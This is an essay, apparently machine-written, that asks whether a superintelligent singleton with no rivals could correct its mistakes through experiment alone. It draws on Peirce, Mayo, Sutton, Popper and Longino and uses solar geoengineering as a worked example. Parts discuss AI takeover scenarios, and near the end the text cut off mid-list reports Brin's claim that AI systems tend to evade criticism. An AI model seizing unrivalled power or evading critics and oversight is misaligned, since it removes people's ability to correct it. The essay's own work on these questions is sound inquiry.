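# Can experiment alone correct a superintelligence that has no rivals?

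## The problem and the proposal: a singleton corrected by experiment

"Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agency that makes decisions at the highest level in the world and has no rival able to overrule it. In writing on artificial intelligence, it usually means a superintelligence (an agent that far outperforms humans at almost every mental task) that has outgrown or defeated all its competitors. Such an agent could still hold false beliefs. States, firms and scientists find many of their mistakes because somebody else points them out or profits from them, but a singleton has no equal to do either. One argument is that it doesn't need an equal, because it can run experiments, and a false belief will lead it to expect results that do not occur.

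How well that argument holds depends on the kind of mistake, because being wrong about how fast a particle falls is a different problem from being wrong about what is worth wanting.

### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enough agents followed and enforced. Bostrom uses the word for both the machine itself and the order it heads.

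A singleton may contain many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, but it faces no powerful outsiders. Bostrom notes that in a divided world, a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, be invaded or lose its people to emigration. It may also acquire foreign technology, and a better-run neighbour may inspire its reformers. A bad singleton would have no such outside influences to correct it. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies within its borders to reduce the danger.

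Some writers doubt that anything could satisfy the definition. Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) questions whether a singleton could prevent every threat, because some threats may eliminate an agency whatever it does, so that it can at best delay them. In the Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons*, the magazine's editor-at-large Wolf Tivy argues that a singleton would break up into warring factions once no external enemy held it together. Tivy also argues that an agent unsure whether to build its civilisation on industrial or organic technology cannot decide by reasoning alone. It has to build both and compare them, and each then has its own resources and interests to defend. A large enough experiment would therefore create rivals to the singleton.

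Tivy also appeals to theorems by Gödel, Löb and Tarski that limit what a formal system can prove about itself. They do not show that a machine must split into factions, and Tivy claims only that they are suggestive. The political argument is stronger, but it rests on analogy with states and human minds, and nobody has a superintelligence to check it against. If Tivy is right, the question of how a singleton corrects itself would not matter for long, but it is worth asking in case Tivy is wrong.

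### Why supremacy is not infallibility

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to a person if that person cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if a human could tell in advance that its estimate would be 10% too high, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate first. Arbital compares this to share prices, which can be badly wrong even though no one can reliably predict in which direction.

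Efficiency in this sense is a relation between two minds, not a measure of how close a belief is to the truth. It supports the argument for experiment in one way, because human critics would have little to offer an agent whose errors they could not foresee, though a rival of equal intelligence might have a good deal to offer.

Other limits come from the physical world. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point to chaotic systems, in which a small uncertainty grows exponentially. After about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the place. More precise measurement helps surprisingly little. If an initial error *e* grows by a factor *g* at each step, it reaches *e* × *gⁿ* after *n* steps, so a forecast that is useful only while its error is below *L* lasts just log(*L*/*e*) / log(*g*) steps. In pinball, according to the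 forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every collision. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by one collision, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by fewer than nine.

Heninger and Johnson note that the long-run statistics of a simple chaotic system may be predictable even when its exact path is not, though in harder cases the statistics themselves shift unpredictably. Their more ordinary point, that a theory deserves trust only in the conditions under which somebody has tested it, matters more for experiment.

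Could simulation take the place of tests? One reply to *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, another forum post, predicts that errors will almost disappear at extreme levels of intelligence. Such an agent would model atoms to simulate molecules, then molecules to simulate cells, and so on up to people and the world. Because millions of identical parts share the same few parameters, a modest amount of data would be enough to determine them. The reply adds the condition that the real world has the same shape as the simulation. That is a belief about the world like any other, and if it is false, running the simulation longer will not reveal the error. The post's author is less hopeful, and says in answer to a different comment that no existing knowledge will help a superintelligence that attempts something radically new, and that the superintelligence could kill people by accident.

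Winning doesn't prove much about judgement either. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that a moderately superhuman AI could defeat humanity because of human incompetence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* claims that human intelligence would be enough for a "wise singleton" to take over much of the accessible universe. But "wise" here means patient and alert to existential risks. Bostrom assumes the singleton has these qualities, and supremacy would not by itself provide them.

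### The argument in steps

So a singleton will make mistakes, and it will have no rival to catch them. The case for relying on experiment instead runs like this:

1. Some of the singleton's beliefs about the world may be false.
2. False beliefs yield false predictions.
3. The outcome of an experiment does not depend on who rules.
4. So a singleton that tests its predictions will meet its errors.
5. So it needs no competitors to correct it.

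Step 3 gives the argument its appeal, because even a ruler who can jail critics cannot make a particle fall more slowly by decree. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the computer scientist Richard Sutton provide much of the support for this view, while the philosopher Karl Popper and the writer David Brin put more weight on criticism by other people. The conclusion in step 5 would still be true if rivals could help find errors faster or with fewer resources. To refute it, an opponent has to identify errors that a rival could catch but experiment would not correct.

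### A singleton that cools the planet

Suppose a singleton decides to cool the Earth by stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, the gas turns into tiny particles, and the particles reflect some sunlight back into space. The idea came from volcanoes. Gruener and Visioni write in *We can safely experiment on reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Here's how* that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C. In models, about 12 million tonnes a year would offset 1°C of warming.

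The physics is less settled than those round numbers imply. Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, an interview with Gruener, reports a factor-of-two disagreement on basic aerosol physics. Much of the uncertainty starts in the aircraft's wake, where mixing determines how concentrated the gas is, and therefore how many particles form and how large they grow. Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* argues that uncertainty at this stage carries through to every later one. Larger particles fall out of the stratosphere sooner, according to Reflective's research roadmap, so an error in predicting their growth leads to an error in predicting how long the cooling lasts. Reflective also says that models do not reliably reproduce even the imperfect observations from Pinatubo.

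Gruener works at Reflective, which wants field experiments to go ahead, so its account of how much we would learn from them calls for some caution. But *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, in which the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor warns of damage to the ozone layer, rainfall and harvests, also says that climate models miss part of the atmosphere's complexity.

The proposed outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering could improve knowledge of chemistry and of how particles spread, but they are too small to show what the full programme would do to the climate. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes experiments that would release about one kilogram of aerosols, less than a plane flight emits. Gruener and Visioni note that the eruption of Mount Ruang in 2024 injected about 300,000 tonnes, a fortieth of the 12 million tonnes the programme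 would use every year, and had no measurable effect on global climate. *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection* compares proposals by mass and finds that plans for early deployment would release about ten million times as much as the largest proposed experiments. A singleton could run tests between those sizes, but as they approached the size needed to reveal a climate effect, they would become harder to distinguish from the programme itself.

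### What a check has to achieve

An experiment can correct the singleton only if the error has an observable effect, the singleton interprets that effect correctly, and it then changes course.

If the singleton underestimates how quickly particles clump together, they will grow too large and fall too soon, and instruments can record that. But a one-kilogram release won't reveal an error about what 12 million tonnes a year would do to rainfall. Even measurable effects need interpretation, since a disappointing year might be due to bad particles, a warm ocean or a faulty satellite. And a singleton that has read the evidence correctly may still continue, because the downsides of stopping look too great or because it does not care about the harm.

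An experiment can only provide evidence. The agent whose judgement is in doubt must still interpret it and act on it. Among Bostrom's protective mechanisms, a flourishing neighbour also provides evidence, which a singleton could partly replace by running two regions under different policies. Unlike an experiment, an invading army can change a state's course even if its rulers never admit a mistake.

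Geoengineering research already offers small examples of outsiders changing a project's course. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes SCoPEx, a Harvard project to release chalk-like particles from a balloon. The researchers dropped a test flight over Sweden after organised resistance and gave up the whole project in 2024. In May of that year, the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt a separate experiment in cloud brightening. The opponents did not need to convince either group of researchers in order to stop them. This does not show that either group was wrong, and the opponents may have prevented useful knowledge.

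### Other minds as critics and as subjects

Other minds can play two roles in the singleton's experiment, and the argument for experiment treats them very differently. A farm's harvest, unlike its rainfall, depends on the farmer as well as the weather, so a farmer who plants a different crop because the summers have changed is part of the world on which the singleton is experimenting. If the same farmer argues that a blight, rather than the particles, ruined the harvest, the farmer is acting as a critic of the experiment.

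A singleton that rules billions of people does not need critics to learn from them. It can observe how they eat, move, trade and protest without giving anyone the power to obstruct its plans. Their behaviour may also surprise it. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, though they present this as a judgement on an open question.

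Step 3 is weaker for human subjects than for particles, because the result of an experiment on people can depend on who rules them. A farmer who fears the ruler, for example, may report a good harvest after a bad one. The singleton could weigh the grain itself, but it would have more trouble measuring whether people accept the new climate if they have reason to hide their opinions.

Critics need not be competitors. A singleton could employ inspectors, let them repeat its measurements and reserve the right to ignore them. They might help read a trace, but they could not force the singleton to change course, and they would work only as long as it allowed them to.

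### Where the argument could fail

A flawed experimental design threatens step 4, the claim that testing reveals errors, because a result can match the prediction of a false hypothesis for unrelated reasons. In the cooling programme, the singleton might credit its particles with a cool year caused by a natural shift in the oceans.

Suppose instead that the test works and the prediction fails. The singleton knows that something is wrong, but it can replace a false belief only with an explanation it can consider. If the particles vanish too quickly, it may keep adjusting their size because it has never thought of the chemical reaction that is removing them. Philosophers call the missing explanation an unconceived alternative, and it may prevent the singleton from correcting in step 5 the error it met in step 4. Arbital's notion of efficiency assumes that a superintelligence can consider at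 least as much as humans can, but the truth may still not be among the possibilities it considers.

Step 4 also applies only to a singleton "that tests its predictions", and an agent may have reasons not to test them. Tests take time and resources, and an agent confident of the answer sees little to gain from them. A singleton convinced that sulphur dioxide is the best material might never try the chalk-like particles that SCoPEx meant to release, and never learn whether they do less harm.

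Some tests would reveal the error but leave nobody able to use the result, which breaks step 5. A full-scale release could wreck the harvests and industries that the singleton depends on. Even if the singleton stopped in time, the planet might not return to its original state. *SAI Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, a set of collected notes, describes a "termination shock" in which the particles disappear within two to three years after injection stops, and the warming they had masked comes back in full.

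Mistaken final values, meaning errors about what to want for its own sake, cause a problem as early as step 2. The wish for a cooler planet, unlike a belief about particle size, does not clearly predict any measurement. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the central argument of Bostrom's book, includes the thesis that cognitive abilities do not determine an agent's final goals. If that is right, becoming a better scientist need not make the singleton want better things. It could confirm every prediction and reach its target temperature to a tenth of a degree, yet still be wrong to value the global average over the people whose rains failed.

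## The case that nature is check enough

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce looks for a way to settle beliefs without depending on rulers. He compares four methods. Some people hold on to what they already believe and avoid anything that might change their minds. Others accept what a state or a church tells them, and the authorities silence anyone who disagrees. Many philosophers adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Scientists let their beliefs depend on an "external permanency", by which Peirce means something our thinking cannot affect.

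Peirce points out that science is the only method of settling beliefs that can be applied wrongly. When a state settles doctrine by decree, the only test of its success is what the state thinks, so it cannot fail. A superintelligence with no rivals could likewise declare that the aerosols it released had cooled the planet. But once it agrees to judge the result by thermometer readings, it can be wrong by its own standard.

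Peirce also claims that anyone who has enough experience and reasons about it long enough will reach the same true conclusion. If that is right, it shouldn't matter whether a million investigators do the work or only one.

Peirce does give other people a role in correcting belief, though. Stubborn believers lose confidence when they meet people who think differently and start to think those people's opinions may be as good as their own. Peirce makes an exception for hermits, and a singleton is in something like a hermit's position. He also rejects private revelation as a check, because an external permanency must be able to affect everyone.

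A defender of the lone experimenter can answer that other people only start the doubt in this account, and that nature settles it. Failed predictions can also start doubts. Peirce mentions the inconvenience awaiting a man who resolves to believe that fire will not burn him. But he also insists that doubt has to be real, and that writing down a question does not produce it. So the defender needs a singleton that not only can run experiments but is also prepared to give up a belief when a prediction fails.

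### Does finding an error repair it?

Peirce claimed that experimental inquiry corrects itself. A conclusion may be wrong at any stage, but an investigator who keeps applying the same method must eventually correct it. According to *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)* (Bakalis, 2010), Peirce at first thought only induction, the experimental testing of hypotheses, had this power. From 1903 he held that three kinds of reasoning have to work together. Abduction produces a hypothesis, deduction works out its predictions, and induction tests them.

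The philosopher of science Larry Laudan objected, in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (1981), that showing a theory to be false does not produce a better one. If a superintelligence with no rivals saw particles vanish sooner than its theory predicted, it would still need a new theory to explain why.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, defends Peirce in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2005). She notes that Laudan distinguished two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, science has a method for finding a replacement closer to the truth than the refuted theory. In the weak version, science can only judge whether a replacement someone has already proposed is closer.

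Mayo replies that Peirce meant a more practical kind of correction. Experimenters correct their data and assumptions as well as their conclusions, and they can do so during a single inquiry. Mayo discusses Peirce's example of someone who uses a census to work out death rates at each age. People tend to report round numbers, so the returns should show too many 20-year-olds, but far more men give their age as 21 than as 20. Young men had reasons to want to seem older, and a statistician who knows this can estimate how many of the reported 21-year-olds were really 20, producing a table more accurate than the original answers.

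Peirce had seen the same thing in astronomy, where the catalogued position of a star is far more accurate than any of the observations behind it. When the errors are independent, averaging *n* measurements reduces the typical random error by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred observations give a position about ten times more precise than one does. But if every observation has the same bias, averaging doesn't reduce it. The census statistician could remove a bias only because the figures had a suspicious bump and the reason for it was known.

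Mayo's argument answers a common criticism, that Peirce had shown self-correction only for numerical estimates. She holds that numerical and other tests differ in degree, because an experimenter can sometimes calculate how reliably a test finds errors and sometimes only judge it roughly. Her argument gives less support to the strong version of the thesis. It relies on a "repertoire" of known errors and ways to check for them, but someone can use such a repertoire to correct a census without having any new ideas about why people die.

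Laudan's objection is not an argument for rivals, however. A rival that refutes the singleton's theory may also have nothing better to offer. If the problem is a shortage of alternatives, the singleton could try to generate more itself and use experiments to help choose among them.

### What makes a test severe

An experimental result does little to support a claim when it would probably have been the same even if the claim were false. Mayo therefore says that a claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. So the same experiment can be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another.

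Suppose the singleton makes a valve for its aerosol aircraft and runs it 500 times without a failure. If each trial has the same failure rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of 500 passes in a row is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰

If the valve's true failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 500 trials is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A valve that bad would almost certainly have failed at least once, so the trials severely test the claim that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A clean record is likely even at that rate, so it gives the singleton little reason to believe that the rate is below 0.1%.

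| True failure rate | Chance that 500 trials all pass | Chance that 5,000 trials all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 61% |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. If the fleet will open its valves a million times a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means about a thousand failures a year, yet 500 trials would probably have shown none.

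The calculation gives 0.7% whether the singleton likes its valve or is suspicious of it. Bayesian reasoning, by contrast, starts with a prior, the probability given to each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and updates it as results come in. Peirce distrusted priors for scientific theories because nobody can gather statistics from many universes to find out how often matter consists of atoms. He thought that merely subjective probabilities recorded people's prejudices. Bayesians answer that everybody has to start somewhere and that enough evidence will outweigh most starting points. The calculation uses no prior, so its result doesn't depend on who is right. But the singleton still has to decide which claims to test and how small a probability is small enough.

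Peirce also ranked predictions by how surprising they would be if the hypothesis were false. He thought a theory gained more support from predicting a different kind of event than from predicting more of the events that suggested it. If the singleton built its aerosol model from surface temperatures after the Pinatubo eruption, a correct forecast of how much the stratosphere warms would be stronger evidence for the model than another correct forecast of surface temperature.

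The "pooh-pooh argument", as Peirce called it, is at the bottom of the ranking. It accepts a claim because nothing has contradicted it yet. A false belief accepted this way may get corrected eventually, but, as Mayo remarks, "with a bang". People can't avoid such reasoning in everyday life, but Peirce would not count it as science. An unchallenged ruler could easily mistake the lack of contradiction for a long record of success.

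Some critics read Peirce as promising the truth only in an endless future. Bakalis reports that Malcolm Rutherford, for example, argued that social experiments are too short to benefit from a method that corrects itself only in the indefinite long run. The same objection would apply to a singleton that has to decide this century how much sulphur dioxide to release.

Mayo thinks this objection confuses two ideas. One is that an estimate gets closer to the truth as the sample grows without limit. The other is that an experimenter can work out how often a test of a given size would mislead if repeated many times, and use that figure to judge the result they actually got. If ten good scales all show that somebody has gained no weight, we can conclude that any gain is too small for the scales to detect. We don't need infinitely many weighings, because we know how unlikely ten good scales are to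 miss the same change.

Mayo makes severity depend on a sound link between the data and whatever produced them, such as the calibration of a scale. In the valve trials, a broken failure sensor would report 500 passes for any valve, and the calculation that gives 0.7% would no longer describe the test. Mayo's remedy is to test the sensor too. This needn't require an endless series of tests, because the experimenter can install a valve known to leak and check whether the sensor detects the leak.

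### How a team guards against its own wishes

An investigator who wants a particular answer can get it from honest data by looking at enough of them. Mayo imagines researchers who hope to show that hormone replacement therapy is good for women. They compare treated and untreated women on 20 factors, pick the one on which the treated women look best, and report that the improvement is significant at the 5% level. That level means that, for a single factor chosen in advance, chance alone would produce such a difference 5% of the time. With 20 independent factors, the probability that at least one of them crosses the line by chance is

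1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

So the researchers would probably have found something to report even if the treatment did nothing. As a precaution, Peirce required investigators to choose what they were testing before they saw the data. They don't need an opponent for this, as long as they follow the rule.

Physicists often go further and hide the answer from themselves. In a blind analysis, they might add a secret number to the measurements, or keep the crucial part of the data hidden, until they have decided how to process the data. Without blinding, they may keep looking for mistakes while the answer is unwelcome and stop as soon as it looks right. With it, they can still want a certain result, but they can't steer the analysis towards it.

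In 2010 LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States built to find gravitational waves (ripples in space from events such as merging black holes), tested its scientists with a fake signal. A small group of colleagues planted it in September by moving the detectors' mirrors. Everybody knew that this might happen, but the group kept the date and details secret. The scientists analysed the signal for months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before they learned in March 2011 that it was fake.

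The false signal tested whether the LIGO team could recognise a real one. If the analysis had missed it, the team would have had less reason to trust its earlier failures to find anything. Because the analysts didn't know whether the signal was genuine, they could not save their best work for a real one. Outsiders contributed very little. LIGO shared the analysis with Virgo, its European partner, but the scientists could plant the signal, find it and reveal that it was false without a rival team.

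A single agent would have to arrange the same secrecy inside itself. It could let a sealed random process decide whether to plant a signal, or have one part of itself decide and another analyze the data. That seems feasible without a rival. But the exercise covers only signals that somebody knew how to fake, and at LIGO the people who kept the secret were separate from the people they were testing.

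A harder case came in September 2011, when the OPERA experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy reported that neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, seemed to arrive from CERN, 730 km away near Geneva, about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The OPERA team had used a blind analysis, working with out-of-date timing corrections until its methods were settled, but this didn't help because the fault was in the equipment. A badly connected fibre-optic cable delayed the time signal from a GPS receiver, which made the neutrinos' arrival look earlier than it was.

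OPERA's own physicists found the problem with the cable and announced it in February 2012. They also found a clock running at slightly the wrong rate, which had the opposite effect on the result. But they had also asked other scientists to scrutinize the result, and several groups did. CERN sent shorter pulses of neutrinos, which ruled out a mistake about when each particle had set off. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, timed neutrinos and found no sign that they travelled faster than light. A third detector there, LVD, had recorded some of the same cosmic-ray particles as OPERA, so physicists could compare the two sets of times to work out when OPERA's clock had gone wrong.

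An advocate of experiment can cite most of this episode as support. ICARUS helped because it had a different clock, and a singleton could build two detectors with different clocks. No outsider had to win an argument with OPERA or force it to stop. But nobody can tell from the episode whether the team would have searched its cables as hard, or as soon, without the whole profession watching. The team also had an unusually strong warning, since the result contradicted a century of evidence for relativity. If the loose cable had shifted a wrong result to exactly the speed of light, the team would have had much less reason to check it.

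### Machines that check their own knowledge

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error), wanted AI systems to check themselves in this way. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) proposes a "verification principle", under which a machine can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it is able to check what it knows without human help. Sutton's slogan for the older approach is "Never program anything bigger than your head", because a system that relies on people to find its mistakes cannot grow beyond what people can monitor.

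Sutton had in mind large databases of facts that programmers entered by hand, such as "birds have wings". The machine cannot find out whether birds do have wings. Early chess programmers had a similar problem, because the rules they wrote for choosing moves in each kind of position interfered with one another in ways nobody expected. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, checked a move by searching through the positions it led to. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it relied on a scoring function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. The backgammon program TD-Gammon did assess and improve its own scoring function, which Sutton counts as one of its great strengths.

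In a note from the day before, Sutton (2001) asks what a robot would need in order to know what a chair is. A camera and a program that labels certain shapes as chairs would connect the word to the world, but people would still have to say which labels were right. If the robot can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can check and improve the labels on its own. Sutton also describes a robot that labels something a doorway and then cannot pass through it. Unless the robot can detect that failure, it will repeat the mistake until a person corrects it.

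Sutton accepts that a robot learning to recognise a "sittable thing" will class a table with the chairs if it can sit on it comfortably, and that its concepts may differ from people's. A singleton does not need to share our concepts to predict the world correctly. But experiment can correct its errors only if it measures success accurately. A robot whose pressure sensor always registers "seated" would class every object in the room as sittable, much as a timing fault made neutrinos appear faster than light in the OPERA experiment. Faulty instruments could mislead an automated laboratory in the same way.

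Sutton has since extended the idea from knowledge to discovery. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system produces different options, tests them, and keeps the ones that work. An ordinary language model produces plenty of variation but, in Sutton's view, has no way to tell which of its new ideas are good, so it loses the good ones along with the rest.

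Evaluation can come from a person choosing the best of several pictures, but it can also come from a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton mentions AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code as systems that have such a test and can therefore make real discoveries. The Decoder adds that nobody knows how well the approach will work beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks. Sutton's scheme also partly answers Laudan's objection, because it requires generating alternatives before testing begins. A replacement may therefore be available when a theory is refuted, though nothing guarantees that the alternatives include the right one.

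### The echo chamber

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay, Sutton and fellow reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver argue that an AI trained only on human writing and judgements will inherit human mistakes, however sophisticated it becomes. To escape them, they argue, it has to act in the world and see what happens. This differs from the usual cure for an echo chamber, which is to let in people who disagree.

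They ask what such an AI would have learned in earlier periods. An AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem as the work of spirits in things. With training material from 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, and with material from 300 years ago, to Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results.

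This is a serious challenge to the view that rivals are the answer. Ten competing AIs trained on the same 300-year-old library would probably all be Newtonians. They could correct one another's arithmetic and expose one another's bad faith, but still agree on a false theory because none of them had seen an observation that counted against it. A single AI with a good enough telescope would be better placed to discover the error. The actual history is less clear than this example, because scientists argued with one another while they experimented, and Silver and Sutton don't try to separate the two influences.

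Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to rewards, the signals that measure how well a learning system is doing. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anybody runs it, the system learns what the expert expects to work and cannot discover a strategy the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A system meant to reduce global warming might receive a reward based on measured carbon dioxide.

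Their human example is a cake. An expert can judge the recipe, or somebody can eat the cake and report whether it was tasty. Both involve a person, but the expert judges in advance, while the eater, like the farmer who changes crops, is part of the experiment. (Silver and Sutton would also use people's feedback to correct the rewards themselves, which is a question about values rather than facts.)

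Good evidence supports the general approach in areas where answers are easy to check. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and produced a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof checker rejects any invalid step, whoever proposes it, though it is not a rival mathematician and has no theories or interests of its own.

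Game-playing systems are a more awkward example because many of them learned by playing against copies of themselves, which someone who thinks rivals are necessary could count as competition. But the copies had no independent power and the programmers could delete them, so a singleton could have as many such opponents as it liked and remain a singleton.

Silver and Sutton admit that games and simulators have closed rules and precise rewards, while real problems mostly don't. Physical tests also take time, and even a drug designed by an AI must go through lengthy trials. They think this might limit how fast AI can improve itself. It also means that a singleton's mistakes about drugs, crops or climates may last for years before the results come in.

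### Would a superintelligence need many experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, believes that experiments matter much less to a superintelligence than they do to us. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, a civilisation of very clever humans receives a slow series of images from another universe and works out a great deal about the senders from the first few. Yudkowsky argues that human scientists extract far less than all the information in their observations. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple might think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame.

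If he is right, a singleton could avoid many mistakes without much testing. It would also inherit centuries of human records, which may contain overlooked evidence against many accepted beliefs. Mercury's orbit had puzzled astronomers for decades before Einstein explained it, and a better mind could perhaps have worked out relativity from the old observations alone.

But Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, possibly as a less likely theory than Newton's. For an apple near the ground, the two theories' predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can record. The film would look the same whichever theory was true, so by Mayo's standard it doesn't test one against the other.

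Peirce had a related doubt about pure reasoning. In a passage that Mayo discusses, he says that mathematicians correct their errors less surely and less quickly than experimenters do, and he gives the example of an error in Euclid that went unnoticed until non-Euclidean geometry was developed. A superintelligence would presumably have found that error sooner. But to decide between Newton and Einstein, it would need to observe something their theories predict differently, such as Mercury's orbit or the rate of a very accurate clock carried up a mountain.

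## The case that a check needs other minds

Popper agreed with Peirce that observation should decide between theories, but he denied that someone working alone could do science by observing. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagines a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories and an observatory on his island. Crusoe has unlimited time, and he bases everything in his papers on observation and experiment. Popper supposes that Crusoe's theories match those scientists accept, but he still calls them "revealed" science, a label he also gives to a correct scientific book that came to a clairvoyant in a dream.

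Crusoe's results are right, so Popper's complaint must be about how Crusoe reached them. Nobody else can check Crusoe's work or correct the prejudices that come from his life, so Popper thinks Crusoe was almost as lucky to find the truth as the clairvoyant was. Crusoe also never has to explain his experiments to somebody who wasn't there, and Popper thinks people learn to argue clearly only by doing that.

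Popper's best example is reaction time. Astronomers used to time a star by watching it cross a wire in the telescope while they listened to a clock, and each observer was early or late by a characteristic amount. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed an assistant whose times were about 0.8 seconds later than his own. About 25 years later, the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel compared his timings with his colleagues' and found that skilled observers disagreed consistently. Crusoe might notice if his reaction time changed, but a constant delay would affect all his observations equally, and he would have nobody else's times to compare them with. Even a second observer isn't always enough. Maskelyne was in charge and assumed that his assistant was at fault.

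Popper thought science needs both critics and experiments. In the passage quoted in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he says that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation" of many scientists, not from each one's efforts to be objective. A scientist may be certain of a theory, but competitors will take that as a challenge. The two sides settle the dispute with experiments that anybody who takes the trouble can repeat.

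The important question for a superintelligence is whether a Crusoe would keep making mistakes that a colleague would have caught, not whether its knowledge counts as science. Popper's point about reaction time bears on this most directly. Jarvie (2023), in *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, reads Popper as making the stronger claim that Crusoe's work would be worthwhile only for a short time before it became no better than soothsaying. Popper also describes a second Crusoe, marooned in early childhood, who masters many situations but never invents language or argument. An AI trained on human writing is more like the first, educated Crusoe, because it has already learned how people argue and could try to argue against itself.

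Jarvie criticises Popper for modelling science on a seminar led by Socrates, in which only arguments count. Real scientists also have to consider factions, funding and senior colleagues. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that scientific institutions must be hierarchical, since only experts can judge experts. So a world with many scientists may still have fewer effective critics than Popper hoped.

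### Assumptions that nobody notices

The philosopher Helen Longino (1996) argues that data alone do not show which hypothesis they support. People connect data to hypotheses using background assumptions, so the same data can be evidence for different hypotheses.

Suppose rainfall drops in one region after the singleton releases its aerosols. An analyst who assumes that ocean temperatures control the region's rain will put the drop down to an unlucky year, while one who assumes that cooling the land weakens the monsoon will blame the aerosols, even if the two agree on every rain gauge reading. If the first analyst works alone, the assumption about the oceans may never come up, because it seems obvious to that analyst and nobody else is there to doubt it.

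Longino's remedy is criticism between scientists with different points of view. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains that a mixed community is better able to recognise and change its assumptions because its members don't all start with the same ones. On this account, as Lee and Schunn explain, objectivity comes in degrees and belongs to communities and their procedures, not to individuals. Longino sets four conditions for a community to have it:

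- It has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Its members respond to criticism, and sometimes change their beliefs because of it.
- They share public standards for judging theories.
- They have roughly equal intellectual authority, allowing for differences in expertise, so that nobody's view prevails merely because that person has power.

A singleton could easily set up journals and publish standards. It could also commit to answering its critics, though nobody could enforce that. The fourth condition, equal authority, is the hardest for it to meet, because it would be free to ignore everything its critics said.

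Critics of Longino doubt that her conditions lead to truth. Freedman (2009) objects that this kind of objectivity amounts to agreement about the standards of a particular context. A community could meet all four conditions and still agree on something false. Longino still gives observation a role, but she claims that it can't correct an assumption people use to interpret it until somebody questions that assumption.

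According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, philosophers also disagree about what criticism is for. Popper thought it eliminates false theories, while the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought it improves them. A lone experimenter has less need of critics on Popper's view, since a failed prediction can also eliminate a theory. But a critic sometimes supplies a better theory, which a refutation doesn't do, as Laudan objected to Peirce.

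### Different delusions

Brin makes a similar argument about AI, but he is as worried about rulers who silence critics as he is about honest mistakes. Brin (2025), in *AI and consciousness*, sets it out in seven steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Everybody is deluded to some degree, and AI systems are too.
2. People generally have different delusions, so they can often see each other's when they can't see their own.
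3. Throughout history, most rulers suppressed the critics who could have exposed their delusions, and they governed badly as a result.
4. Free speech and a flatter society made it harder for the powerful to escape criticism, and people began to find errors faster.
5. AI systems already show a tendency to evade criticism, and more advanced ones probably will as well.
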